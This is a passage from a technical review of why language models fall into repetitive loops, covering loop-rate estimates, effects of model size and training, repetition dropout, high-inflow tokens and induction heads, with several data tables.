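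When at least 20 of the first 200 random prompts reach the target, the method stops and reports that share directly. The next table gives estimates for seven of the ten open-weight models under greedy decoding. The first results column uses Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for every model. The second uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the surrogate for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, while each of the other models serves as its own surrogate.

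| Model | Common prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.0% | 0.088% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.61% | 0.041% |

Using a different surrogate changed the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of more than 50, even though both sets of prompts were gibberish. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating these figures as rates for ordinary use. The figures do show that every model tested, including the two recent ones, can produce extremely repetitive text.

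The method's accuracy is well supported only for the less rare cases. Eshra and colleagues compared it with ordinary random testing in four configurations, and each time its average over five runs fell within the 95% range from random testing. They make no claim about much lower probabilities. The estimate for Qwen3-14B was 0.041%, but it rose to 0.37% with shorter prompts of 20 tokens and to about 1.2% with longer prompts of 80. Some of this variation may be noise, since the estimate rose in both cases.

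GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested only for very long responses, using the common prompts and the companies' default sampling. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, compared with 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. In nearly every such GPT-5.4 response, hidden reasoning used the whole token allowance and the model returned no visible text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was looping. Claude's figure is hard to compare because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts.

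Some of the open-weight models wrote a sensible reply to the gibberish but did not stop there. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite message saying the text was unreadable and asking the user to send it again. It labeled the draft final, made a small change, labeled it final again, and kept going.

A response that has failed to stop usually just runs longer under a higher token limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 20,000 tokens on 16% of the common prompts and 100,000 tokens on 11.5%.

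### Reports on current flagship models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published loop rates for their current flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous version, that it trained the model to select the context that matters instead of repeating unnecessary information. That describes more concise writing, and a model that writes more concisely could still loop occasionally.

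The closest thing to an official figure is Google's 2025 statement to Ars Technica that Gemini's "I am a disgrace" looping bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*). This is only an upper limit, and it is unclear whether "traffic" means requests, users or tokens. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand loops a day for a service handling a million requests a day.

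Developers have since reported much higher rates for particular uses of Gemini 3. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reports loops in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. The model kept checking one small increment after another until it had used all of its 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Another post, *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, describes prompts of more than 5,000 tokens that required an answer in JSON, a strict data format. About 30% of those requests returned no usable answer because the model never stopped checking the format in its reasoning.

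A user in a third thread, *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, blames the format requirement. Software that enforces a format blocks any token that would break it. The user suggests that the model then cannot produce the token it needs to finish. In this case, the model wrote "end." until it ran out of tokens. Moving the format instructions into the prompt solved the user's problem. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in these threads ran a controlled test. People whose requests work also have little reason to post.

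Faults in the hosting software can also look like faults in the model. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a user of NVIDIA's hosting service describes an open-weight model repeating an exclamation mark until it filled its 256,000-token context. The user was testing the model within an hour of its release on the service and expected bugs. Such a loop is evidence of a fault in the model only if it also occurs on other hosts.

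### Which tasks provoke loops

Neither task difficulty nor output length alone explains the differences in loop rates. Most models hardly ever looped on SuperGPQA, whose questions are hard for specialists, but there were many loops on long division, a school exercise. In van Strien's tests, transcriptions of many newspaper pages reached the length limit without looping.

Loops seem more likely when a correct answer looks repetitive, as with the recurring decimals of a fraction, rows of empty table cells or similar lines of code. A model has to track its position in such a pattern to leave it at the right point, and the text just before gives little indication of that position. gpt-oss-20B completed all 192 steps of its division when it numbered them and wrote down each remainder, but it went wrong when it wrote only the digits.

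Tasks with no clear stopping point carry a different risk. An impossible puzzle has no answer that can pass the model's checks, and gibberish contains no request to satisfy. Qwen3-32B found the right answer to the truth-teller puzzle but kept searching for a different kind of answer. By contrast, each AIME problem has a single whole-number answer from 0 to 999, which gives the model a clear stopping point.

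These explanations fit the results, but the studies did not test them separately. LoopBench varies the subject, the length and the chance of reaching an answer together. Giving a model the same division to 20 and to 500 decimal places would show how much length matters, and giving it solvable and unsolvable versions of the same puzzle would show how much the chance of reaching an answer matters.

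## Repetition in models of different sizes

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in their number of parameters, with the same training data, training method and decoding rule. Model families come closest, because one developer trains several sizes in a similar way. In most tested families, the larger models repeat less. However, the improvement slows at large sizes, and differences in training can outweigh it. The size pairs in ETHIC, described earlier, showed no consistent effect of size.

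### Base models with greedy decoding

Li and colleagues measured Rep-2 for several sizes of OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022. With greedy decoding, the score fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases in size reduced it less, and text from the 66-billion-parameter model still had a high Rep-2. They concluded that making a model larger is an inefficient way to reduce repetition.

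The OPT result is now mostly of historical interest because few people use base models with greedy decoding. Li and colleagues reported an average, so the result doesn't show whether the largest model looped completely on some prompts or repeated itself a little on all of them. But it does show that greedy repetition wasn't only a defect of very small models.

### Repeated facts and invented facts

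A larger model can repeat itself less without giving better answers. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings:", followed by the number 1. The rings have only five colors, so a model that names all five still has 20 places to fill. It can then repeat a color, invent one, stop early or change the subject.

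The researchers wrote 95 questions of this kind, none with more than 15 correct answers. They labeled each item in a model's list as correct, invented or repeated. An item could be labeled correct or invented only the first time it appeared, so a wrong answer given ten times counted as one invention and nine repeats.

Pythia, a family of open-weight base models, suits this test because all eight sizes had the same training data and method. With greedy decoding, the larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. Ivgi and colleagues found the same pattern in two other families, OLMo and Llama 2. They left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload. The pattern also held with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, so it doesn't depend on greedy decoding.

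Asking for 25 items forces a model to make errors, so the researchers also tried the prompts without the number. Repeats fell from 16.4 in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Invented items rose only about half as much as repeats fell, and the rest of the fall presumably reflects more correct answers or shorter lists.

Larger models may repeat less partly because they can recall more facts and so have fewer places left to fill, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the same shift occurred on questions with no correct answers. Ivgi and colleagues made these questions by putting fictitious names into real ones, for example by asking for 25 manga drawn by an artist who doesn't exist. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% from larger ones,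 while the share of repeats fell.

Longer training had a similar effect to adding parameters. After training on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated facts. Later versions repeated less and gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more than their base models.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception. It produced fewer items of every kind, including correct ones, because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. When asked for the colors of the Olympic rings, a model should stop after five, but doing so scores no better on Rep-n than inventing 20 more.

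### Reasoning models on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues compared reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table gives the share of responses that looped at temperature 0 under their main 30-gram rule. The first four models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two OpenThinker3 models from QwQ-32B.

| Model | Parameters | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 76% |
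| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |

In both families that come in several sizes, the loop rate clearly falls as models get larger. In the distilled Qwen family, a 21-fold increase in parameters roughly halved it. If the rate kept falling at that pace, getting from 37% to below 1% would take more than five further halvings, each requiring about a 20-fold increase in parameters. Three models are too few for a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows that this improvement is far from eliminating loops.

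Training made a bigger difference than size. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses and the largest distilled Qwen model in 37%, though both have 32 billion parameters. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less often than that distilled model, which is 21 times its size. Size alone also can't explain the gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B, because the student learned from the teacher's text, while the teacher was trained differently. Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in what the student learned, because a perfect copy of the teacher would loop as rarely as the teacher.

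Other pairs in the study show how training affects looping in models of the same size. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, some instruction-tuned models rarely looped, while their reasoning counterparts looped often. But Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often after some additional reinforcement learning (45% of responses) as before it (43%).

The researchers generated 20 responses to each of 60 problems, or 1,200 per model, but greedy decoding produces much the same response each time, so the rates are based on roughly 60 independent cases. The drop from 76% to 37% is too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 49% to 37% could be partly noise. Pipis and colleagues also tested the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and again found that smaller models looped more.

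### Hard problems

A larger model may loop less on a given test only because the problems are easier for it. To measure the effect of difficulty, Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. They then took each model's five easiest and five hardest problems from each of the four 15-problem competition papers. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

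Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The exceptions were the two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often when the problem was easy.

Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for a model of any size there may be problems hard enough to make it loop. If they are right, larger models loop only on harder problems, and they will appear not to loop on a test that was hard for small models. However, difficulty did not cause the Phi-4 loops, and a more capable model could have the same fault.

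A direct test would compare models of different sizes on problems that each one solves about half the time. If the models looped equally often on those problems, size would be reducing loops only by making problems easier. The published split doesn't match difficulty in this way, since a small model's hardest third of the problems is harder for it than a large model's hardest third is for the large model.

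### Two conclusions from similar results

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between model size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But both studies found that the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters looped less often than the one with 7 billion, by 12 percentage points. The rate fell from 49% to 37% on the AIME problems and from 62% to 50% on LoopBench. The next table shows LoopBench rates for three model families at a temperature of 0.6.

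| Family | Parameters | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| | 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| | 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| | 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| | 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7 billion | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
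| | 14 billion | 17.9% | 0% | 17.9% |
| | 32 billion | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |

Qwen3's total loop rate hardly changes with size because two opposite trends nearly cancel. Between 8 and 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell by more than half, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. With 700 problems, both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. Counting only one type of loop would therefore make size appear to reduce or increase Qwen3's overall repetition.

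It is unclear why digit loops increased. A larger model may be more likely to carry a long calculation to the end, which would give it more chances to get stuck in a run of digits.

Across the twelve open-weight reasoning models in the main comparison, the correlation between parameter count and total loop rate is close to zero (about −0.1). This can be explained by the mix of model families, which were trained very differently. Three models with 8 billion parameters had loop rates of 15%, 29% and 41%, a wider spread than between the different sizes of any one family in the table. With only twelve models, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

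Duan and colleagues infer that looping comes from the way models generate text, not from limited capacity. Their data support a weaker conclusion, that size is a poor predictor of looping when training differs. Of the three models with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped least, about half as often as Qwen3-8B. Their results also don't include open-weight models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and Pipis and colleagues found the largest drop in looping between 1.5 and 7 billion.

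Decoding settings can also hide the effect of size. When Duan and colleagues ran the distilled Qwen models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions looped on two, three and two problems respectively. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a mild repetition penalty. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding with no penalty, and found looping rates several times higher on the 2024 and 2025 problems. When only two or three responses loop, a test of 30 problems can't show which size loops least.

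### Repetition across a whole story

Loop rates don't measure how a model reuses wording in text that never loops. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* examines this in stories, some of them as long as novels. It first counts repeated sequences of characters. The word "banana" contains five two-letter sequences (ba, an, na, an, na), and three of them are distinct, so two are repeats. Dividing 2 by 5 gives 40%, which is Rep-2 with letters as the tokens.

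Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii, the paper's author, extends this to sequences of every length and relates the counts to entropy, a measure of variety. The simplest version is

H₂(m) = −log₂ Σ p(w)²

Here p(w) is the share of m-character sequences in the text that are w. The sum is the probability that two sequences picked at random are identical. For "banana" and m = 2, the sum is (1/5)² + (2/5)² + (2/5)² = 9/25, which gives an entropy of 1.47 bits.

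Longer sequences allow more variety, so entropy rises with sequence length m, but it rises more slowly in a text that often reuses long passages. After correcting for the limited length of each text, Tanaka-Ishii fits a curve in which entropy is proportional to m^β. Making sequences four times as long doubles the entropy if β is 0.5, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 if β is 0.35. A higher β therefore indicates less reuse of long passages.

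A second exponent, η, describes how the longest repeated passage grows with the length of the text. In a text of n characters, the length of that passage is proportional to (log₂ n)^η, so a higher η indicates longer word-for-word repeats.

Tanaka-Ishii asked each of four OpenAI models for 100 long stories in 20 parts. She compared the stories with human-written texts of matching length from Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

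| Model | β, model | β, human | η, model | η, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo reused long passages more than human writers did, and the two GPT-5 models reused them less. GPT-5's stories averaged about 600,000 characters and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 35,000, but human scores stayed fairly stable over that range, so length doesn't explain the difference. The human texts varied much more than the models' did, especially in η, so the human averages describe writers as a group better than they describe any one book.

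Text that repeats less than human writing is not necessarily better. Novelists return to names, phrases and earlier events on purpose, and Tanaka-Ishii suggests that current models do this less. If a repetition score keeps falling as models advance, it can drop below the human level and get further from it.

The paper describes these changes as effects of model size, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and newer generations also differ in training data and methods. The only two models from the same generation are GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and GPT-5 has a slightly lower β. The results are good evidence that OpenAI's newer models repeat long passages less, but they only weakly support additional parameters as the reason.

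### Repeating later

A model can also improve by writing more text before it starts to repeat. Xu and colleagues measured this with survival curves, which show the share of runs that have not yet collapsed into repetition at each point in the output. Larger models collapsed later and less often than smaller ones.

Xu and colleagues designed the prompts to cause loops. Their prompt set is also named LoopBench, but it is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' benchmark. Some prompts require long lists of people and places in a strict format. In others, the model must draft an interpretation of a story, correct it, expand it and start again, with no instruction to finish. The main tests used only two models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs.

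Those runs ended at 2,500 tokens, and a run that is free of loops at that point may still collapse later. Suppose a small model has a 0.1% chance of collapsing into a loop at each token and a large model has a 0.02% chance. After 2,500 tokens, 92% of the small model's runs and 39% of the large model's would have collapsed. After 16,000 tokens, 96% of the large model's runs would have collapsed, even though its chance of collapsing at each token is a fifth of the small model's.

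The real risk probably varies over the course of a run. When Xu and colleagues added a program that detected and interrupted loops in small models, it intervened mostly between 800 and 1,300 tokens and almost never before 400. If larger models have a similar high-risk range, their risk beyond that range could be lower than in the example. Testing this would require much longer runs.

Ivgi and colleagues found that repetition also increased over the course of a single output. When Pythia-12B listed 25 items, it usually began with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated earlier ones. For every pair of model and dataset they tested, this order was far too consistent to be due to chance. Increasing model size has the opposite effect, replacing repeats with invented and correct answers.

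In ordinary prose, models became repetitive gradually. Ivgi and colleagues had models write biographies of obscure people and measured the share of distinct tokens, which is one minus Rep-1, as the text grew longer. This share was typically between 70% and 80% in Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens. In biographies by the weaker models, it fell below 50% after about 150 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, one of the stronger models, it declined in a similar way but more slowly. A test with short outputs could therefore miss repetition that a stronger model would produce a few hundred tokens later.

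## Repetition in the training data

Models of the same size can loop at very different rates, so part of the cause must be how developers train them. Li and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves because their training text contains repetition. In their account, even well-written articles repeat themselves, and a model that learns to imitate them also learns to repeat.

### Sorting text by repetition

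Li and colleagues tested this on five datasets: Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103), web pages (OpenWebText2), legal documents (FreeLaw), and research texts from PubMed and ArXiv. They followed the same steps for each dataset:

1. They calculated Rep-2 for every training passage and sorted the passages by score.
2. They divided the sorted passages into six shards with equal numbers of words, from the least repetitive to the most.
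3. They trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on each shard.
4. They had all six models continue passages from the dataset's full test set, using greedy decoding, and measured the Rep-2 of the results.

Within each dataset, the Rep-2 of a model's output correlated strongly with the Rep-2 of its training shard and was more than ten times as high. The output's Rep-2 also depended on the kind of text, so models trained on shards from different datasets could repeat themselves to different degrees even if the shards had the same Rep-2.

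Much of the tenfold increase probably comes from greedy decoding. Suppose that in a certain context people repeat an earlier word 30% of the time and otherwise choose among dozens of new words, each with a probability of 5% or less. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would still repeat the word every time under greedy decoding.

Sorting by Rep-2 also changes more than how repetitive each shard is. The most repetitive shards probably contain more lists, statistics and articles about things with long names, any of which could affect how a model writes. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained every model on the same complete dataset.

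### Hiding repeats during training

When GPT-2 predicts a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the prediction. Li and colleagues' method, repetition dropout, sets some of these weights to zero during training:

1. The program finds every pair of adjacent tokens that occurs more than once in a passage.
2. For each of these pairs, it decides at random whether to hide the pair, with a probability of 60%.
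3. If it hides a pair, it hides every occurrence, including the first, by adding minus infinity to the attention scores.
4. It makes these random choices separately for each layer of the network.
5. The model then learns to predict every token in the passage as usual, including the repeated ones.

In "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the rug", the program can hide the ten words that Rep-r counts, while "mat", "and" and "rug" stay visible. Each "cat" belongs to two repeated pairs, so its chance of being hidden in a given layer is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The program hides nothing when the finished model generates text.

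As a control, Li and colleagues trained another model with the same number of hidden tokens, chosen at random. The table shows the results on Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding.

| Training method | Rep-2 | Rep-4 | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 32.64% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 22.66% | 23.50 |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 9.78% | 2.14% | 28.26 |

Hiding repeats lowered Rep-2 by 37 percentage points, compared with 9 for hiding random tokens. Rep-2 remained well above the human baseline of 3.56%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. Repetition dropout reduced Rep-2 from 51.74% to 10.15% on legal documents and from 73.96% to 25.24% on web pages.

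The cost appears in the last column, because a higher perplexity means that the model predicts real text less well. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

The increase from 21.98 to 28.26 means that the probability the model typically gives the correct token fell from 4.5% to 3.5%.

Earlier mentions of a word can help a model predict it. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions from an ordinary GPT-2, its predictions became noticeably less confident for words tied to an article's subject, such as "H. gammarus" in an article about the European lobster. Hiding them had little effect on grammatical phrases or stock expressions, which the model could predict without them. Because copying from the context improves some predictions, training encourages a model to learn it.

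Repetition dropout also reduced repetition in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. After additional training on Wikitext-103, Rep-2 was 11.36% with the method and 54.26% without it. The less repetitive text was not necessarily more accurate. Given a passage about traditional Chinese literary criticism that cites the translator Burton Watson, the model trained without repetition dropout kept repeating that early modernist poets had influenced early modernist poets. The model trained with it invented a scholar named John W. D. Rockefeller and a translation dated 1891, decades before Watson was born.

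Li and colleagues describe the method as controlling how much repetition the training data contains, but it leaves the text unchanged and alters only the model's opportunity to learn to look back at earlier copies. The result is strong evidence that this learned copying causes most repetition under greedy decoding in small models. Only the shard experiment tests the effect of less repetitive text, and it has weaker controls.

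### Instruction tuning

Li and colleagues then examined why chat models repeat themselves less than base models. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of instructions and responses. The first was Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions, the second was 50,000 Wikipedia passages rewritten in this format, and the third combined the two.

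| Tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output | Rep-4 of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | 38.52% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 8.93% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% | 32.29% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% | 36.80% |

Tuning on Alpaca cut Rep-2 by more than two-thirds, while tuning on the Wikipedia data increased it. Formatting examples as instructions is therefore not enough to prevent repetition. Chat models repeat less, perhaps partly because developers tune them on answers with little repetition.

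The comparison has two weaknesses. The test prompts were also Wikipedia passages rewritten as instructions, so their format could lead a model tuned on the combined data to continue in the style of its Wikipedia examples, even if it answered ordinary questions without repeating itself. Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in subject and style, so its lower Rep-2 may not explain the result.

The model tuned on Wikipedia has a slightly lower Rep-4 than the untuned one, but this figure may be a misprint. It is 13 points below the tuned model's Rep-3 of 49.77%, while in the other rows the gap is 2 to 4 points.

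Training on loops doesn't always produce more of them. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix software bugs by imitating recorded attempts. Some of the successful attempts contained loops, such as 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. When the researchers left these attempts in the training data, their 32-billion-parameter model fixed 36.4% of the test bugs, compared with 40.0% when they removed them. But the share of loops among failed attempts that ended without a submitted fix hardly changed (51.2%, compared with 53.7%). Only 3.6% of the new training attempts were repetitive, so a larger share might have had more effect. The training text can't be the only factor, since Pipis and colleagues found that distilled models loop far more than the teachers whose text they learned from.

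### High-inflow words

Fu and colleagues had earlier traced repetition to a different property of language. They start with a simplified model, a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The inflow of a word j is the sum of its probabilities after every word i in the vocabulary:

inflow(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)

If "in" follows "involved" 60% of the time, "interested" 70% and "resulted" 80%, these three words alone add 2.1 to the inflow of "in", which is the sum of its probabilities of following each word. The average inflow across all words can't exceed 1, because the probabilities of what follows each word add up to 1. Text can return to a high-inflow word from many other words, and each time it does, it may repeat what followed that word before.

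Inflow differs from frequency because it gives rare and common predecessors equal weight. A word's frequency is approximately the inflow sum with each term multiplied by the frequency of word i, the preceding word. Fu and colleagues argue that high inflow, rather than high frequency, leads to repetition.

They measure the tendency to repeat with an average repetition probability:

R = Σₖ trace(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

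B is a table of the probabilities of moving from each word to each other word. The diagonal of Bᵏ gives the probability of returning to each word after k steps, and the trace is the sum of that diagonal. The power 2k represents going around the same loop twice. The average number of words that can follow a given word is ζn, so R falls when the model has more possible paths. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on R that rises with inflow, which allows more repetition but doesn't guarantee it.

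Under greedy decoding, a Markov chain always loops unless the text ends first. Each word has only one successor, so once a word recurs, everything after it recurs too. This would happen in any language, whatever the inflow of its words. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real language models by assuming that context changes the probabilities only through small, independent random errors. A model that copies from its context violates that assumption, because copying systematically shifts the probabilities toward earlier phrases.

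Their remedy merges high-inflow pairs into single tokens, recalculates the probabilities and repeats the process. On Wikipedia text, it gave a Rep-r of 28.6%, compared with 32% to 41% for temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. Sampling from the full distribution gave 15.5%, but the perplexity of its text was about seven times that of real text. Even with merging, the sample printed in the paper contains four statements that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom in 1971, with different months and slight changes.

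Li and colleagues argue that merging works because it removes repetition from the training data. In Wikitext-103, 26% of high-inflow pairs occur more than once in the same passage. They compared merging all high-inflow pairs with merging only the repeated ones, and with merging an equal number chosen at random.

| High-inflow pairs merged | Share of training words | Rep-2 | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
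| None | 0% | 47.05% | 32.64% |
| All | 31.1% | 41.91% | 28.35% |
| Repeated pairs only | 8.1% | 43.62% | 27.12% |
| Random pairs | 8.1% | 52.41% | 37.56% |

Merging the repeated pairs achieved most of the benefit while changing about a quarter as many words. Merging random pairs made repetition worse. These results favor Li and colleagues' interpretation, although the gains are small and merging itself changes how Rep-n counts text.

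They made a similar comparison for ScaleGrad, which adjusts training to favor words that have not yet appeared. Applying it to all words reduced Rep-2 from 47.05% to 12.49%. Applying it only to repeated words, which make up 19% of the total, reduced Rep-2 to 17.53%, and applying it to the same number of random words reduced it to 22.97%. The random words alone therefore gave about 70% of the full reduction. Repeated words matter more than others, but they do not explain most of the reduction.

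### Copying inside the network

Other researchers look for the cause in the trained network. Their main candidate is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "the cat sat on the", for example, an induction head can make "cat" more likely.

This view is compatible with the data explanation if repeated text leads the network to develop induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on selections of web text that differed in how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. No induction heads formed when 30% of the passages contained repeated pairs, and higher proportions generally produced stronger heads. In further experiments with artificial text, the results also depended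 on how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second.

Experiments on trained models show that their internal activity directly affects repetition. Yao and colleagues identified activity patterns linked to repetition in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening these patterns made the models repeat more, and switching them off made them repeat less.

Induction heads are probably not the only mechanism behind repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and found that 82% led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then prompted the models to produce the same repeated text by showing them two copies of it. Some attention heads were active in both cases, but others supported the repetition in only one. When the repetition arose from ordinary text, many heads each contributed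 a little.

### Repeated phrases and repeated documents

Two kinds of repetition in the training data can have opposite effects on copying. A phrase that recurs within a document encourages a model to use earlier text to predict it, while a document that appears 100 times in the training data encourages the model to memorize that document.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models mostly on unique text and partly on repeated copies of a small subset. Performance dropped most when the subset was repeated an intermediate number of times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like a model half its size. The repetition disproportionately damaged copying and induction heads. A model normally predicts a paragraph better each time it repeats in the input, but the worst-affected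 models did not improve with extra copies.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of each model's training. In the worst case, a 344-million-parameter model did no better than one trained on unique text with 67% of the computation. The most harmful number of repeats was about 155 for that model and 1,400 for one a tenth its size.

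Both studies measured how well the models predicted text, not how often their output looped, so they don't show that deleting duplicate documents prevents loops. If duplicates weaken induction heads, deleting the duplicates could even strengthen the copying that loops depend on.

Developers also filter out repetition within documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a filter for the OLMo 2 family of open models that removes any document in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times. The developers used it to prevent sudden disruptions during training. It removes documents with extreme loops but leaves the ordinary reuse of names and phrases that Li and colleagues consider important.

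### Different models trained on the same text

If training text alone determined repetition, models trained on the same text should repeat in the same way. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a narrow version of this prediction on 17 existing models. The test gives a model two random tokens with no prompt and takes its most probable next token. It then gives the model only the latest two tokens and repeats the process. Each model is tested on 96 starting pairs.

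The main score is the share of starts that end at a fixed point, a token the model then repeats forever. A model is a "funnel" if at least 30% of starts end at a fixed point and at least 30% end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and every model stayed in the same class when Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with different random starts.

The next table compares models trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text.

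| Model | Parameters | Starts that reach a fixed point | Starts that end at the most common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% | 46.4% |
| RWKV-4 | 169 million | 0% | 47.4% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 3.6% | 59.4% |

Only the Pythia models are funnels, so neither the dataset nor the size determines the result. The type of network doesn't explain it either, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, while RWKV and Mamba are not. Both Pythia models and the larger GPT-Neo most often reach the same token, a line break. Pythia then keeps producing line breaks, while GPT-Neo goes on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the models reach and that something else about the network determines whether they keep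 repeating it.

Every model must eventually loop, even one with a low score, because there are finitely many pairs of tokens and the same pair always leads to the same next token. The score counts only loops of one token and does not include loops that alternate between two.

Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on The Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Both models were funnels, with scores of 45.8% and 42.7%. The result is little evidence for or against Li and colleagues' explanation, which concerns phrases repeated within a passage. The comparison is also imperfect because the smaller dataset ran out before training ended, so the second model was trained on much of it twice.

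The test did not support the high-inflow theory. In 12 of 13 models, the most common final token had high inflow, but it was also a common token. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, it had unusually high inflow in only one model.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that these results can't overturn Li and colleagues' experiments. The models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order, and Pythia is the only funnel among the families trained on The Pile. The relationship between fixed points and Rep-n is unknown. Adding a nine-token prompt can change a model's class, and with the last 16 tokens as input instead of the last two, the score fell to zero in four of the six models tested. Training several kinds of network on the same sorted shards, then measuring Rep-n in ordinary text, would compare the two explanations more directly.

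## How a loop starts and why it continues

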